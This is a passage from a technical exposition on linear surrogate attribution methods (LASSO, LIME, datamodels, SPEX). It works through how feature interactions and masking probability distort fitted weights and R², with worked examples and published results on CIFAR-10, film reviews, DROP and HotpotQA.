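When each input is kept with probability p = 0.9, few masks remove two inputs from the same small group. Suppose the model outputs 1 if two particular inputs are both present and 0 otherwise. 81% of masks keep both inputs and 18% remove just one, and a plane can match the output exactly at those three combinations. The surrogate goes wrong mainly in the 1% of masks that remove both, where it predicts about −0.81 instead of 0.

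Exclusive-or rises from 0 to 0.78 for a similar reason. Each input has a weight of −0.8 at p = 0.9 and +0.8 at p = 0.1, because adding an input usually turns the output off when the other is nearly always present and on when the other is nearly always absent. Two experimenters could query the same model, fit it equally well, and report opposite signs for every input, with each sign correct for the masks used.

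The linear fit to majority moves the other way, from 0.75 down to 0.32. Marichal and Mathonet use this function to show how the interaction between two inputs depends on the third. The interaction between inputs 1 and 2 is 1 − 2·p_3, which is zero at p_3 = 0.5 and −0.8 at p_3 = 0.9. If input 3 is nearly always present, either of the other two is enough for a majority, so they become substitutes. Keeping more of the input therefore makes some models look more additive and others less. A close fit at p = 0.9 or above doesn't rule out strong interactions of the "all required" kind.

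The surrogate may also fit poorly on masks drawn with a different p. The best surrogate for "both present" at p = 0.9 is g = −0.81 + 0.9·m_1 + 0.9·m_2. On masks drawn at p = 0.5, its R² falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The R² of the exclusive-or surrogate falls from 0.78 to −1.69, much worse than predicting the mean. Anyone reporting R² should therefore say which masks it refers to, and choose them to match the question. Masks that remove little are suited to asking what would happen if a few sentences were missing. For asking what the text contributes as a whole, masks drawn at p = 0.5 are a better match, though the model then sees texts with about half their content gone.

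Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that a function could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. They think this is unlikely for training data, since a network probably changes little when its training set grows by 20%. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but less so for a prediction that relies on ten particular examples together. Each of those examples has a weight in the linear fit of 0.5⁹ (0.002) at p = 0.5 and 0.6⁹ (0.010) at p = 0.6, five times as much.

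Averaging an input's weight over all values of p from 0 to 1 avoids having to choose p. Marichal and Mathonet show that this average is the input's Shapley value, the game-theoretic score that Kernel SHAP estimates. For "all k present", each input gets 1/k. But the two inputs of an exclusive-or get zero, because the positive weights at low p cancel the negative ones at high p. "Both present" and "at least one present" both give their inputs 0.5, so the scores don't show whether the answer needs both sentences or just either one.

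### Products of continuous inputs

Global surrogates usually take column values as inputs, and there the average level of each column has the effect that p has for masks. Suppose the explained model returns x_1·x_2, where the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1. Write each input as its mean plus a deviation, x_i = μ + e_i. Then

x_1·x_2 = μ² + μ·e_1 + μ·e_2 + e_1·e_2

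The three varying terms are uncorrelated. The linear ones have variance μ² each and the last has variance 1, so

R² = 2μ²/(2μ² + 1)

When a model multiplies two independent inputs, each with mean μ and variance 1, the best linear fit gives each input a weight of μ, the mean of the other input. The fit explains a share 2μ²/(2μ² + 1) of the output's variance, which is 0 at μ = 0, 0.67 at μ = 1 and 0.98 at μ = 5.

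A property valuer's model might multiply floor area by price per square metre. If each column's mean is four times its standard deviation, a linear surrogate reaches an R² of 0.97, even though the model only multiplies. If the inputs instead varied symmetrically around zero, the model would have no main effects and the surrogate's R² would be 0. Centring the columns before running the LASSO doesn't cause this drop, because the model still receives the original values. The R² depends on how large those values are relative to their spread.

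The formula for exclusive-or is almost the same. If we code presence as 1 and absence as −1, the product of the two inputs is −1 when exactly one is present and 1 otherwise. This is exclusive-or with its output relabelled. Each input has mean 2p − 1 and variance 4p(1 − p), so R² is 2·(2p − 1)²/(2·(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)). At p = 0.9 this gives the 0.78 in the table.

With continuous inputs, a low R² can't distinguish an interaction from a curved effect. The model x_1², which has only one input, expands to μ² + 2μ·e_1 + e_1². For a normal input, e_1² is uncorrelated with e_1 and has variance 2, so R² is 4μ²/(4μ² + 2), the same as for the product. An R² of 0.67 could therefore mean that two columns interact or that a single column has a curved effect. Masks don't have this ambiguity, because their inputs have only two states.

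### Interactions act as extra noise

Interactions also make the linear part harder to estimate. Each recorded output is the sum of the linear terms and a remainder r(m), which contains all the terms for groups of two or more. The remainder is uncorrelated with every column of the mask table, so it acts like random noise in a regression on only those columns. The variance of this noise, V, is the sum of the squared coefficients that the surrogate leaves out.

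The earlier estimate of how many queries the LASSO needs assumed no noise, so the residual had variance s·λ² for s relevant inputs. With interactions the variance is s·λ² + V, and the same reasoning gives

n > 2·log(d − s)·(s + V/λ²)

Raising λ would reduce the last term, but λ has to stay below the coefficients of the relevant inputs. In the table, λ is half of those coefficients, the context has 98 sentences, and p = 0.5. In the middle column the sentences have separate effects. In the last column they have the same main effects, but the output changes only if all of them are present.

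| Relevant sentences | Queries if effects are separate | Queries if all are required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 | 55 |
| 3 | 27 | 173 |
| 5 | 45 | 988 |

These figures are rough, and the middle column is slightly below what Wainwright's exact formula gives. The last column grows because V does. For k required inputs, V is the square of a single-input coefficient multiplied by 2^k − 1 − k, which is 1 for two inputs, 4 for three and 26 for five. The 32 queries that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used would be enough for three sentences with separate effects but far too few for three that the model needs together.

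Unlike ordinary noise, the remainder r(m) doesn't average away with repeated queries, because running the model again on the same mask gives the same r(m). Training noise does average away, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest repeating each training run 10 to 50 times to estimate the average output for one subset. If most of the unexplained variance comes from interactions, new masks are a better use of computation than repeats.

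For irrelevant inputs, r(m) still behaves like noise. It depends only on inputs that affect the output, so it is independent of the columns for irrelevant inputs. Those columns correlate with it only by chance, as they would with real noise, so with enough masks the LASSO finds the main effects. Saunshi and colleagues estimate that a sparse surrogate needs roughly S·log(d)/ε² masks, where S is the number of non-zero weights and ε is the permitted error. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many masks.

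### One weighted sum with an unknown curve

A low R² doesn't always mean that the weights mislead. Suppose the output is some function h of a single weighted sum,

y = h(w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d)

where nobody knows h, which may even jump from one value to another. Suppose also that the inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the squares of the true weights w add up to 1. Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, proved that the LASSO still finds the weights, up to a common factor.

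The reason is a property of normal variables. Call the weighted sum u. Each input splits into a part that follows u and a part e_j that is uncorrelated with it:

x_j = w_j·u + e_j

For normal inputs, uncorrelated parts are also independent, so e_j averages to zero whatever the value of h(u). The average product of the output with input j is therefore

average of y·x_j = w_j × (average of h(u)·u)

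The last factor, a, is the same for all inputs. The best linear weights are a·w_1, …, a·w_d, so their ratios are correct whatever h is. Non-linearity only changes a and adds noise.

Plan and Vershynin measure that noise by two numbers. The first, σ², is the average of (h(u) − a·u)², the part of the output that a straight line through u misses. The second, η², is the average of the same squared error multiplied by u², so it gives more weight to errors far from the centre. With at least a certain multiple of s·log(d/s) queries, the distance between the LASSO weights and a·w is, with 99% probability, at most a constant times

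(σ·√(s·log(d/s)) + η)/√n

This result applies to the version of the LASSO that caps the sum of the absolute weights, when the cap is exactly the size of a·w. A more general bound covers a cap that is too loose, and the result extends to correlated normal inputs if no combination of them is nearly redundant.

If a model returns only the sign of the weighted sum, 1 or −1, then a is √(2/π), about 0.80, and σ² is 1 − 2/π, about 0.36. The linear R² is 2/π, and more queries will not raise it, but the fitted weights still converge to about 0.80 times the true ones. Majority voting has the same limit, because the sum of many coin tosses is nearly normal, so a large majority vote behaves like the sign of a normal variable. The theorem helps to explain why the LASSO had worked on yes-or-no data before there was a theory to support its use.

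An experimenter who can choose which output to record may be able to undo h. Saunshi and colleagues consider a model whose probability of classifying an image correctly is an S-shaped function of the share of related training images that are present. The probability contains interactions, but its log-odds are an exact weighted sum, so a linear fit has an R² of 1. They suggest this is one reason datamodels fit so well, since Ilyas and colleagues recorded a margin closely related to the log-odds. A change of scale would not help with the functions in the table of masks above, because they take only two values and any rescaling would only shift and stretch them.

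The theorem does not extend to interactions in general. One reason is that the factor a can be zero. If h is symmetric, such as u² or the absolute value of u, the contributions of u and −u to the average of h(u)·u cancel, and all the weights converge to zero. Genzel and Kutyniok (2018), in *The Mismatch Principle*, give this as a case where linear methods are unsuitable. Exclusive-or at p = 0.5 is an example, because its output depends only on how many of the two inputs are present and is the same for none as for two.

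Mask entries are also binary rather than normally distributed. If each entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability, a model that returns the sign of x_1 gives the same output on every mask as one that returns the sign of x_1 + ½·x_2, because ½·x_2 is too small to change the sign. Genzel and Kutyniok point out that no method could tell these models apart. The LASSO gives input 2 a weight of zero in both cases. This correctly explains the outputs, since removing input 2 never changes them, but it is the wrong estimate of the second model's internal weight, and more queries can't fix that error.

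A more serious obstacle is that most models combine several weighted sums. Genzel and Kutyniok show that for normal inputs, the LASSO then converges to one particular mixture of the separate sets of weights, and the proportions depend on the unknown function that joins them. A neural network with one hidden layer is a model of this kind, since each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum. Even a simple product is:

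x_1·x_2 = ¼·(x_1 + x_2)² − ¼·(x_1 − x_2)²

Both squares are symmetric functions, so when the inputs are centred on zero, each contributes nothing to the mixture and both weights are zero. The theorem for a single weighted sum does not rule this out.

A weaker guarantee holds for any function, however its inputs interact. Genzel and Kutyniok prove that if the inputs are independent and the output depends on only s of them, the best linear approximation gives every other input a weight of exactly zero. The inputs need not be normally distributed, and the output need not depend on a single weighted sum of them, so the result covers random masks once their entries are centred and scaled. Given enough queries and a suitable λ, the LASSO will therefore leave out the inputs that have no effect, but it will find the others only if their main effects are large enough. In an exclusive-or of two inputs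 at p = 0.5, both main effects are zero, so the LASSO would select neither input, however many masks the experimenter drew.

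## When interactions make the selected inputs misleading

In an exclusive-or, neither input has a main effect for the LASSO to detect. More often the relevant inputs do have main effects, but the sizes of those effects poorly predict how the model's output changes when an input is removed from the actual text. The LASSO can then select the wrong inputs even with unlimited queries.

### Five inputs that only work together

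Suppose a model's output depends on six sentences:

f(m) = m1·m2·m3·m4·m5 + 0.2·m6

The first five inputs might be steps of an argument that is worthless if any step is missing, and the sixth might be a remark that helps a little on its own. With all six present, the output is 1.2. Removing any one of the first five lowers the output by 1, and removing the sixth lowers it by 0.2.

A linear surrogate fitted to coin-toss masks reverses this order, ranking the sixth sentence above each step of the argument. Each step has an effect only when the other four are present, which happens in 1 mask out of 16, so its weight is 0.0625. The sixth sentence always adds 0.2, so its weight is 0.2. Centring and scaling the columns halves these weights to 0.031 and 0.1, and the LASSO selects only the sixth sentence for any λ between those two values. A reader would conclude that the model used the remark and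 ignored the argument, but deleting the argument's five sentences would cut the output from 1.2 to 0.2.

More queries allow a smaller λ, which brings in the missing sentences. By the estimate used above for noisy interactions, selecting all six in a context of 98 sentences takes about 1,000 masks. The ranking is still wrong, because even after refitting, the sixth sentence has 3.2 times the weight of each of the others. With 32 masks, there is a 36% chance that no mask keeps all five steps. The product is then zero in every row of the data, so no regression method could detect it.

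The surrogate accurately approximates the model on texts with half their sentences missing, where the argument is almost never intact, but the reader wanted to know how the model behaves on the complete text.

### Inputs that can replace each other

Now suppose two sentences state the same fact and either is enough, so f = m1 + m2 − m1·m2. At p = 0.5 the best linear surrogate is

g(m) = 0.25 + 0.5·m1 + 0.5·m2

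The surrogate predicts that removing either sentence from the full text will lower the output by 0.5, but the output doesn't change. It correctly predicts a drop of 1 when both are removed. The LASSO selects the right sentences here, but their weights suggest that each contributes half of the output, when either sentence alone is enough to produce all of it.

With five interchangeable sentences, each matters only when the other four are missing, so each weight is again 0.0625. Five necessary sentences get the same weights, even though removing any one of them destroys the answer, while removing four interchangeable sentences does no harm.

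Masks that keep more of the text distinguish the two cases but hide the interchangeable sentences. The sixth sentence has a weight of 0.2 throughout.

| Share of sentences kept | Weight of each of five necessary sentences | Weight of each of five interchangeable sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 67% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.0001 |

The necessary sentences rank above the sixth sentence only if masks keep more than about 67% of the text. The interchangeable sentences rank above it only if masks keep less than about 33%, so no single choice of p ranks both kinds above it.

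Both patterns can occur in one input. Kang and colleagues divided a photograph of a dog with a basketball into a 6 × 8 grid, blurred random cells, and asked a vision-language model what was in the photograph. Cells showing different parts of the dog were partly redundant. The dog and the ball together raised the probability of the answer "A dog playing with a basketball" by more than the sum of their separate effects.

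### "Never fails"

Negation can also give a weight the wrong sign. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) used a language model trained on film reviews to score the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The sentence scored +0.98 in full and −0.96 with "never" masked. They split the score into AND terms (Möbius coefficients), each of which counts only when all its words are present. The terms for "never" alone and "fails" alone were strongly negative, and the term for the pair was strongly positive.

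The earlier table gave the sizes of seven terms for this sentence, and a conference poster on SPEX by Kang and colleagues gives their signs. The triple (+0.97), the pair "never, fails" (+0.70) and "impress" (+0.37) are positive. The pair "never, impress" (−0.53), "fails" (−0.61), "never" (−0.45) and "to" (−0.01) are negative.

The poster calls these Fourier coefficients, but they make more sense as AND terms. Both readings give 0.44 for the full sentence. With "never" and "fails" both masked, the AND reading gives 0.36, while the Fourier reading gives 3.62, which would make "Her acting to impress" about eight times as positive as the original. The calculations here use the AND reading, which is an inference from the numbers. The linear R² for this sentence is then 0.22, down from the 0.29 given earlier under the Fourier reading.

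| Word | Drop in score when only this word is masked | Linear weight at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| never | 0.69 | −0.12 |
| fails | 1.06 | −0.02 |
| impress | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Masking any of the three words makes the score negative, but the LASSO with λ = 0.1 would select only "impress". "Fails" matters most in the actual sentence, yet it has almost no weight because its effect depends on the other two words. Adding "fails" changes the score by −0.61 when "never" is missing, by +0.09 when "never" is present without "impress", and by +1.06 when both are present. These effects nearly cancel when averaged over masks that keep or drop each word by a coin toss.

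The signs of the weights also depend on the masks. The weight of "fails" becomes positive when masks keep more than 51% of the words, and the weight of "never" when they keep more than 60%. Kang and colleagues found that marginal methods gave both words positive scores, which would be consistent with masks that remove few words.

### Deleting several inputs at once

People often use a surrogate to predict the effect of deleting a whole group of inputs, by adding up the weights. Saunshi and colleagues worked out exactly how far wrong this sum can be. Take a random mask, delete every input in a group I, and average the drop in output over all the starting masks. The result is

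average drop = p·Σ b_i − Σ (−1)^|T|·(p/(1 − p))^(|T|/2)·c_T

The first sum is over the inputs in I. The second is over every subset T of I with two or more inputs, where |T| is the number of inputs in T and c_T is the Fourier coefficient of T.

This follows from how each mask entry is centred and scaled into z_i. Deleting input i fixes z_i at −√(p/(1 − p)). Any product term that still contains an undeleted input averages to zero, so only groups entirely inside I affect the result. The weights are multiplied by p because deleting an input that the mask had already removed changes nothing.

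For two inputs at p = 0.5, the formula reduces to ½·(b1 + b2) − c12. If the output requires both inputs, the weights are each 0.5 and c12 is 0.25, so deleting the pair lowers the output by 0.25 on average. If either input is enough, the weights are the same but c12 is −0.25, so deleting the pair lowers the output by 0.75 on average. The single effects sum to 0.5 in both cases.

The effect of a deletion also depends on the starting point. Across random masks, deleting all five steps of the argument lowers the output by 0.031 on average, and the single effects add up to five times that. Starting from the full text, the same deletion lowers the output by 1, and the five weights add up to less than a third of that.

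A high R² doesn't rule out a large error when masks rarely delete the group in question. Saunshi and colleagues show that the second sum is smaller than √V/(1 − p)^(|I|/2), where |I| is the size of the deleted group and V is the variance that the surrogate misses. If R² is 0.99, √V is a tenth of the output's standard deviation. The bound on the error from deleting four inputs is then 0.4 standard deviations at p = 0.5, but 10 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, only 1 mask in 10,000 deletes all four, so the surrogate could be badly wrong about those masks without noticeably lowering R².

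Errors of this kind arise in a simple model. Research on rare training examples suggests that a network classifies an unusual image correctly only if it has seen enough similar ones. Saunshi and colleagues model this with a threshold function that outputs 1 if more than half of a set of related images is in the training data and 0 otherwise. The table gives exact values for ten related images at p = 0.9.

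| Images deleted | Average drop | Sum of single drops | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.020 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.027 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 30 |

Each of the ten images has a weight of about 0.007, so almost any penalty would remove them all from the list. But deleting five of the images makes the network fail nearly every time.

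Saunshi and colleagues state that for p above 0.5 the ratio is at least (2(1 − p))^(1−k)/k when k images are deleted, which grows exponentially with k. Their proof uses approximations, and the bound is too high for small sets. It gives 31 for four deletions, where the true ratio is 17. The true ratio does grow exponentially, though. With 100 related images, the drop from deleting 40 is about 8 × 10^19 times the sum of the single drops.

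### Recording a logit instead of a probability

By contrast, when Ilyas and colleagues deleted training images from CIFAR-10, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number deleted, or more slowly. Saunshi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the recorded output was the margin, which is close to the log-odds. They suspect the same about the close linear fits.

Replace the hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that the log-odds of a correct answer are 20 times the share of related images present, minus 10. For ten related images this gives:

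| Related images present | Probability of a correct answer | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.9997 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Deleting one image from the full set lowers the probability by 0.0003, and deleting five lowers it by 0.5, about 345 times the sum of the five individual drops. The log-odds fall by 2 with every deletion, so on that scale all the interaction terms in the group formula are zero and the weights of any group sum to the effect of deleting that group.

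When a model is very confident, its probability barely changes until several inputs are removed, so a LASSO fitted to masks that remove few inputs may select none of them. This is a good argument for recording a logit, as ContextCite does, rather than a probability, as LIME does.

However, a list based on logits can contain inputs whose deletion barely changes the probability. In the table, the first deletion moves the log-odds as much as the fifth, but the probability of the right answer stays close to 1. The argument also requires a smooth curve, because with the hard threshold the probability is exactly 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite.

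### Interactions that no change of scale removes

In a weighted sum, adding an input changes the output by the same amount regardless of the other inputs. A rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can change the size of a rise, but it can't turn a rise into a fall or create a change where there was none. So if an input raises the output in one context and lowers it or has no effect in another, no such rescaling will make the model additive.

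This rules out most of the examples above. "Fails" raises the score next to "never" and lowers it elsewhere, and an exclusive-or has the same problem. In the SPEX experiments, the score was already a logit. A step of the five-part argument has no effect unless the other four are present, and one of two interchangeable sentences has no effect if the other is present.

In a weighted sum, adding the same sentence to two inputs changes both outputs by the same amount, so it cannot reverse their order. Suppose sentence 1 alone gives an output of 0.3 and sentence 2 alone gives 0.2, but with sentence 3 added the outputs are 0.5 and 0.8. Every sentence helps in these comparisons, but the order reverses, so no rescaling of the output can turn it into a weighted sum here either.

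When there are only two inputs and each raises the output whether or not the other is present, some rescaling of the output always removes the interaction, but it need not be the logit. *ProxySPEX* looked for interactions between CIFAR-10 training images using the same margin as the datamodels, and still found redundant groups, whose joint influence was smaller than the sum of their separate influences, and synergistic groups, whose joint influence was larger. Logit targets probably remove much of the interaction caused by saturation and leave the rest.

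### Reading a zero, a sign and a ranking

A zero weight is evidence that adding the input changes the output very little on average over the masks used. The input may still affect the output when the rest of the text is present.

One extra query can test all the zero coefficients together by keeping only the selected inputs and comparing the output with the original. In the six-sentence example, this gives 0.2 instead of 1.2, which exposes the mistake. For the film review, keeping only "impress" gives 0.37 instead of 0.44, so the test passes even though masking "fails" alone would make the score negative. Removing each input separately catches that case but misses interchangeable inputs. Doing both takes one query more than the number of inputs, or 99 for a 98-sentence context, and still leaves most groups of inputs untested.

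A positive sign supports the claim that the input raised the output on average, but not necessarily in this particular case. Other methods, such as SHAP, also have this problem. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) show SHAP scores for a model that predicted high demand for rental bikes on a winter day. Winter and the humidity had positive scores, and the moderate temperature had a negative one. When they grouped inputs that interact, season, humidity and temperature formed a single group with a positive effect, because the day was dry and warm for winter. An experimenter with enough masks can look for this without new queries by checking whether an input's estimated effect has the same sign with and without another selected input.

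Ranking inputs by weight compares their average effects at one value of p, but it is a weaker guide to which inputs to delete together. *ProxySPEX* reports that sets chosen by accounting for interactions changed the output over 20% more than sets chosen by marginal methods. The largest weights can all belong to inputs that substitute for each other, or to inputs that matter separately, while a necessary group ranks lower. Someone who wants to know which three of 98 sentences to delete should at least fit the surrogate to masks that delete about three, since coin-toss masks delete about 49. Even then, most masks will not delete the chosen three together, so that deletion should be tested with a separate query.

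## How well linear surrogates fit real models

Examples such as the five-step argument show how badly a linear surrogate can fail, but not how often this happens with real models. To find out, some researchers fit a surrogate and test it on new masks, while others estimate the total size of the interactions without fitting a surrogate. Both kinds of result are easy to misread because interactions are only one of several causes of a poor fit.

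### Three sources of error

A fitted surrogate can miss part of the variance in f(m) for three reasons. With too few queries, chance correlations distort its weights. The L1 penalty shrinks the weights it keeps and drops inputs with small effects. The explained model may also combine inputs in ways that no weighted sum can reproduce. Only this last error comes from the explained model itself. More queries and a smaller λ reduce the other two.

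Plotting R² against the number of queries separates the first source from the rest. The table shows an invented case with 100 inputs, where the best weighted sum explains 60% of the variance and interactions account for the other 40%. The table assumes a least-squares fit and uses the d/(n − d) approximation from the datamodel example.

| Queries | R² on the masks used for fitting | R² on new masks |
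| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two columns approach 0.60 from opposite sides. More queries will improve the surrogate only until the columns meet.

If the experimenter chooses λ by cross-validation, λ falls as queries accumulate, and the loss from shrinkage falls with it. A fixed λ leaves some loss however many queries are made, though it may be small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fix λ at 0.01. With 98 sentences and many masks, that adds at most about 0.04 to the average squared error, which hardly matters if the logit usually moves by 1 or more. To measure the loss from the penalty in a particular case, the experimenter can refit the selected inputs by least squares, or fit all the inputs without a penalty if there are enough queries, and compare R² on new masks.

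If the explained model always returns the same number for the same mask, the remaining error comes from interactions. Retrained networks can return different numbers for the same mask, so the randomness of training also lowers the level at which their curve flattens out.

The measured R² is an estimate. With 100 new masks and a true R² of 0.5, it will usually fall between 0.36 and 0.64. That is precise enough to tell a good surrogate from a bad one, but not to rank two similar methods on a single text.

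A rank correlation such as the linear datamodeling score makes a surrogate look better than R² does, partly because it ignores distortions of scale and partly because correlations are on the scale of the square root of R². If the outputs and predictions are roughly normal, an R² of 0.60 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.76, and an R² of 0.30 to one of about 0.53. A score of 0.8 would then still leave about a third of the variance unexplained.

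### Measuring interactions without fitting a surrogate

A datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights, so finding the level at which its error stops falling can take hundreds of thousands of trained networks. Saunshi and colleagues devised a test that estimates the error of the best linear surrogate without computing its weights.

The test uses pairs of related masks. The first mask, m, keeps each input with probability p. Each entry of the second mask, m′, is independently copied from m with probability ρ and otherwise drawn afresh with the same p. The masks are identical when ρ = 1 and unrelated when ρ = 0. The quantity h(ρ) is the product of the model's outputs on the two masks, averaged over many pairs.

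This average contains information about interactions because a product term for a large group is unlikely to survive the redrawing. The term for a single input has an average product of ρ between the two masks. For a pair of inputs it is ρ², since both entries must be copied, and for a group of k inputs it is ρ^k. Terms for different groups average to zero. Therefore

h(ρ) = B0 + B1·ρ + B2·ρ² + B3·ρ³ + …

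where B0 is the squared mean of f, B1 is the sum of the squared coefficients of single inputs, B2 is the same sum for pairs, and so on. The error of the best linear surrogate is B2 + B3 + …, which equals h(1) − B0 − B1.

The last step is to estimate h at a few values of ρ and fit a polynomial with no negative coefficients to the results. Its constant term estimates B0 and its slope at zero estimates B1. In the example where both sentences are required, h(ρ) = 1 + 2ρ + ρ². The estimates would be h(0) = 1, h(0.1) = 1.21, h(0.2) = 1.44 and h(1) = 4, so B0 = 1 and B1 = 2. The error is h(1) − B0 − B1 = 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, as in the table of four masks at the start.

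A small ρ amplifies errors in h because B1 is a slope. At ρ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in h becomes an error of about 0.1 in B1. A larger ρ reduces this amplification, but the terms for bigger groups are then no longer negligible, and a simple polynomial can't separate them. Saunshi and colleagues prove that with a degree-2 polynomial and ρ near √ε, the number of queries needed for an error of at most ε grows as 1/ε³, regardless of the number of inputs. Fitting a surrogate with S non-zero weights takes about S·log(d)/ε² queries.

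If we ignore the unknown constants, the test needs 1,000 queries at ε = 0.1. With 50,000 training images, of which 100 matter, the LASSO would need about 108,000. For a context of 98 sentences, of which three matter, it would need about 1,400. For contexts, fitting the surrogate and checking it on new masks is therefore about as fast as running the test, and it also produces an explanation.

### What the test found on CIFAR-10

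Saunshi and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained networks on random halves of a set of 10,000 training images. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on every subset to average out the randomness of training. The 36,000 networks took about 30 seconds each to train, or 300 hours in total. They classified about 71% of test images correctly. Saunshi and colleagues recorded the margin as the output.

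The normalised residual is the error of the best linear surrogate divided by the average of f². It was below 0.1 for almost half of the images. The fit was good for images that the networks classified confidently, whether correctly or incorrectly, and much worse for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

The estimates are somewhat noisy. Those based on ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 across images, although degree-2 and degree-3 polynomials gave similar results.

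The normalised residual divides the error by the average of f², which includes the squared mean, B0, whereas R² compares the error with the variance of f. A normalised residual of 0.1 therefore does not imply an R² of 0.9. For the two required sentences, the normalised residual is 1/4, but 1 − R² is 1/3. The difference grows quickly as the mean moves away from zero. In the following table, the surrogate's R² is fixed at 0.60 and the margin's variance at 1.

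| Average margin | Normalised residual |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.015 |

A mediocre surrogate can therefore get an excellent score on an image with an average margin of 5. Even a surrogate that always predicted the mean, with an R² of 0, would have a normalised residual of only 0.04.

Another of their results suggests that this happened often. For about 44% of the images, h(ρ)/h(1) was above 0.9. When ρ is 0.2 or less, redrawing removes at least 80% of every term except the constant, so a ratio above 0.9 requires B0 to be at least 87% of the average of f². For those images, the normalised residual could not have been much above 0.1, no matter how strongly the training images interacted.

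The pattern near the decision boundary has the same weakness. Saunshi and colleagues leave the pattern for future work, but the table shows that images with margins near zero would score worse even if linear surrogates fitted every image equally well. Real interactions may also contribute, but the published summary doesn't have enough detail to separate the two explanations.

Anyone who runs the test can avoid the problem, because the numbers needed for R² are already there:

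R² = B1/(h(1) − B0)

For now, the better evidence that datamodels fit well comes from the original experiments, where the datamodels' outputs tracked the true margins within individual images and correctly predicted the effect of deleting training images.

### Words, sentences and short answers

Kang and colleagues measured R² for language models when they tested SPEX, a method that adds interaction terms to the surrogate. They used three tasks:

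- 160 film reviews, which DistilBERT, a small text classifier, labelled as positive or negative. The inputs were words, and f was the logit of the positive class.
- 100 passages from DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting. The inputs were words.
- 100 sets of Wikipedia extracts from HotpotQA. The inputs were sentences.

Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, answered the DROP and HotpotQA questions. For these two tasks, f was the log-perplexity (the average negative log-probability per token) of the model's original answer.

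The comparison used two linear surrogates, LIME with the LASSO and distance weights, and a ridge regression on coin-toss masks with a cross-validated penalty. Their R² values differed by at most 0.02 in all but one group of texts. Each cell below gives the average R² of the ridge surrogate, followed by that of SPEX.

| Inputs per text | Reviews (words) | DROP (words) | HotpotQA (sentences) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
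| 8–15 | 0.84, 1.00 | | 0.38, 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.75, 0.97 | | 0.49, 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.68, 0.93 | 0.29, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.66, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.51 | 0.53, 0.63 |
| 128–255 | 0.63, 0.82 | 0.43, 0.67 | |
| 256–511 | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.44, 0.48 | |
| 512–1,023 | 0.61, 0.73 | 0.48, 0.55 | |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59, 0.71 | | |

The low linear scores must be due almost entirely to interactions, because sampling error was small. Each text got between 16,128 and about 43,000 queries, depending on its length. For texts of up to 14 inputs, that is more than the number of possible masks. For a review of 1,500 words, the d/(n − d) approximation suggests that sampling error lowered R² by only about 0.015. Interactions account for about 16% of the variance in the shortest reviews, 40% in the longest, and between 47% and 71% in the two question-answering tasks.

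The gap between the two numbers in a cell understates this share, because SPEX does not find every interaction. On DROP, SPEX reached only 0.48 to 0.67, leaving a third to a half of the variance unexplained by either surrogate.

An output that requires three sentences to all be present has a linear R² of 0.43. HotpotQA questions are answerable from at most three sentences, and the linear surrogates scored between 0.38 and 0.53. These scores are consistent with the model combining facts, but they don't prove it, since many other functions have the same R².

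Linear surrogates fitted long reviews worse than short ones, but on DROP and HotpotQA they generally fitted longer texts better. The table doesn't show why the trends differ.

 
The groups contain different texts, so length itself may not be the cause.

For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX scored 0.71 and the linear surrogates scored 0.59, even though SPEX's formula had an average of only 82 terms, far fewer than one per word.

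SHAP scores were much worse predictors, with an R² of 0.62 for the shortest reviews and −17 for the longest. They are designed to add up to the model's output for the full text, so they are a poor basis for predicting its output when half the words are missing.

### Where the LASSO levels off

The SPEX table gives results at only one large query budget per text, so it doesn't show how fit changes with the budget. *ProxySPEX* compares the LASSO, SPEX and ProxySPEX (a successor to SPEX that needs fewer queries) at four budgets of α·d·log₂(d) queries, where d is the number of inputs and α is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The formula gives longer texts more queries so that the problems are about equally hard at every length.

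| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | Queries at α = 2 | Queries at α = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| MS-COCO | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 |

The MS-COCO examples are photographs with captions. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, processed them, and f was the loss CLIP was trained to minimise. DistilBERT again classified the reviews. For the question-answering tasks, *ProxySPEX* names 8-billion-parameter Llama models in its main text and Llama-3.2-3B in its appendix.

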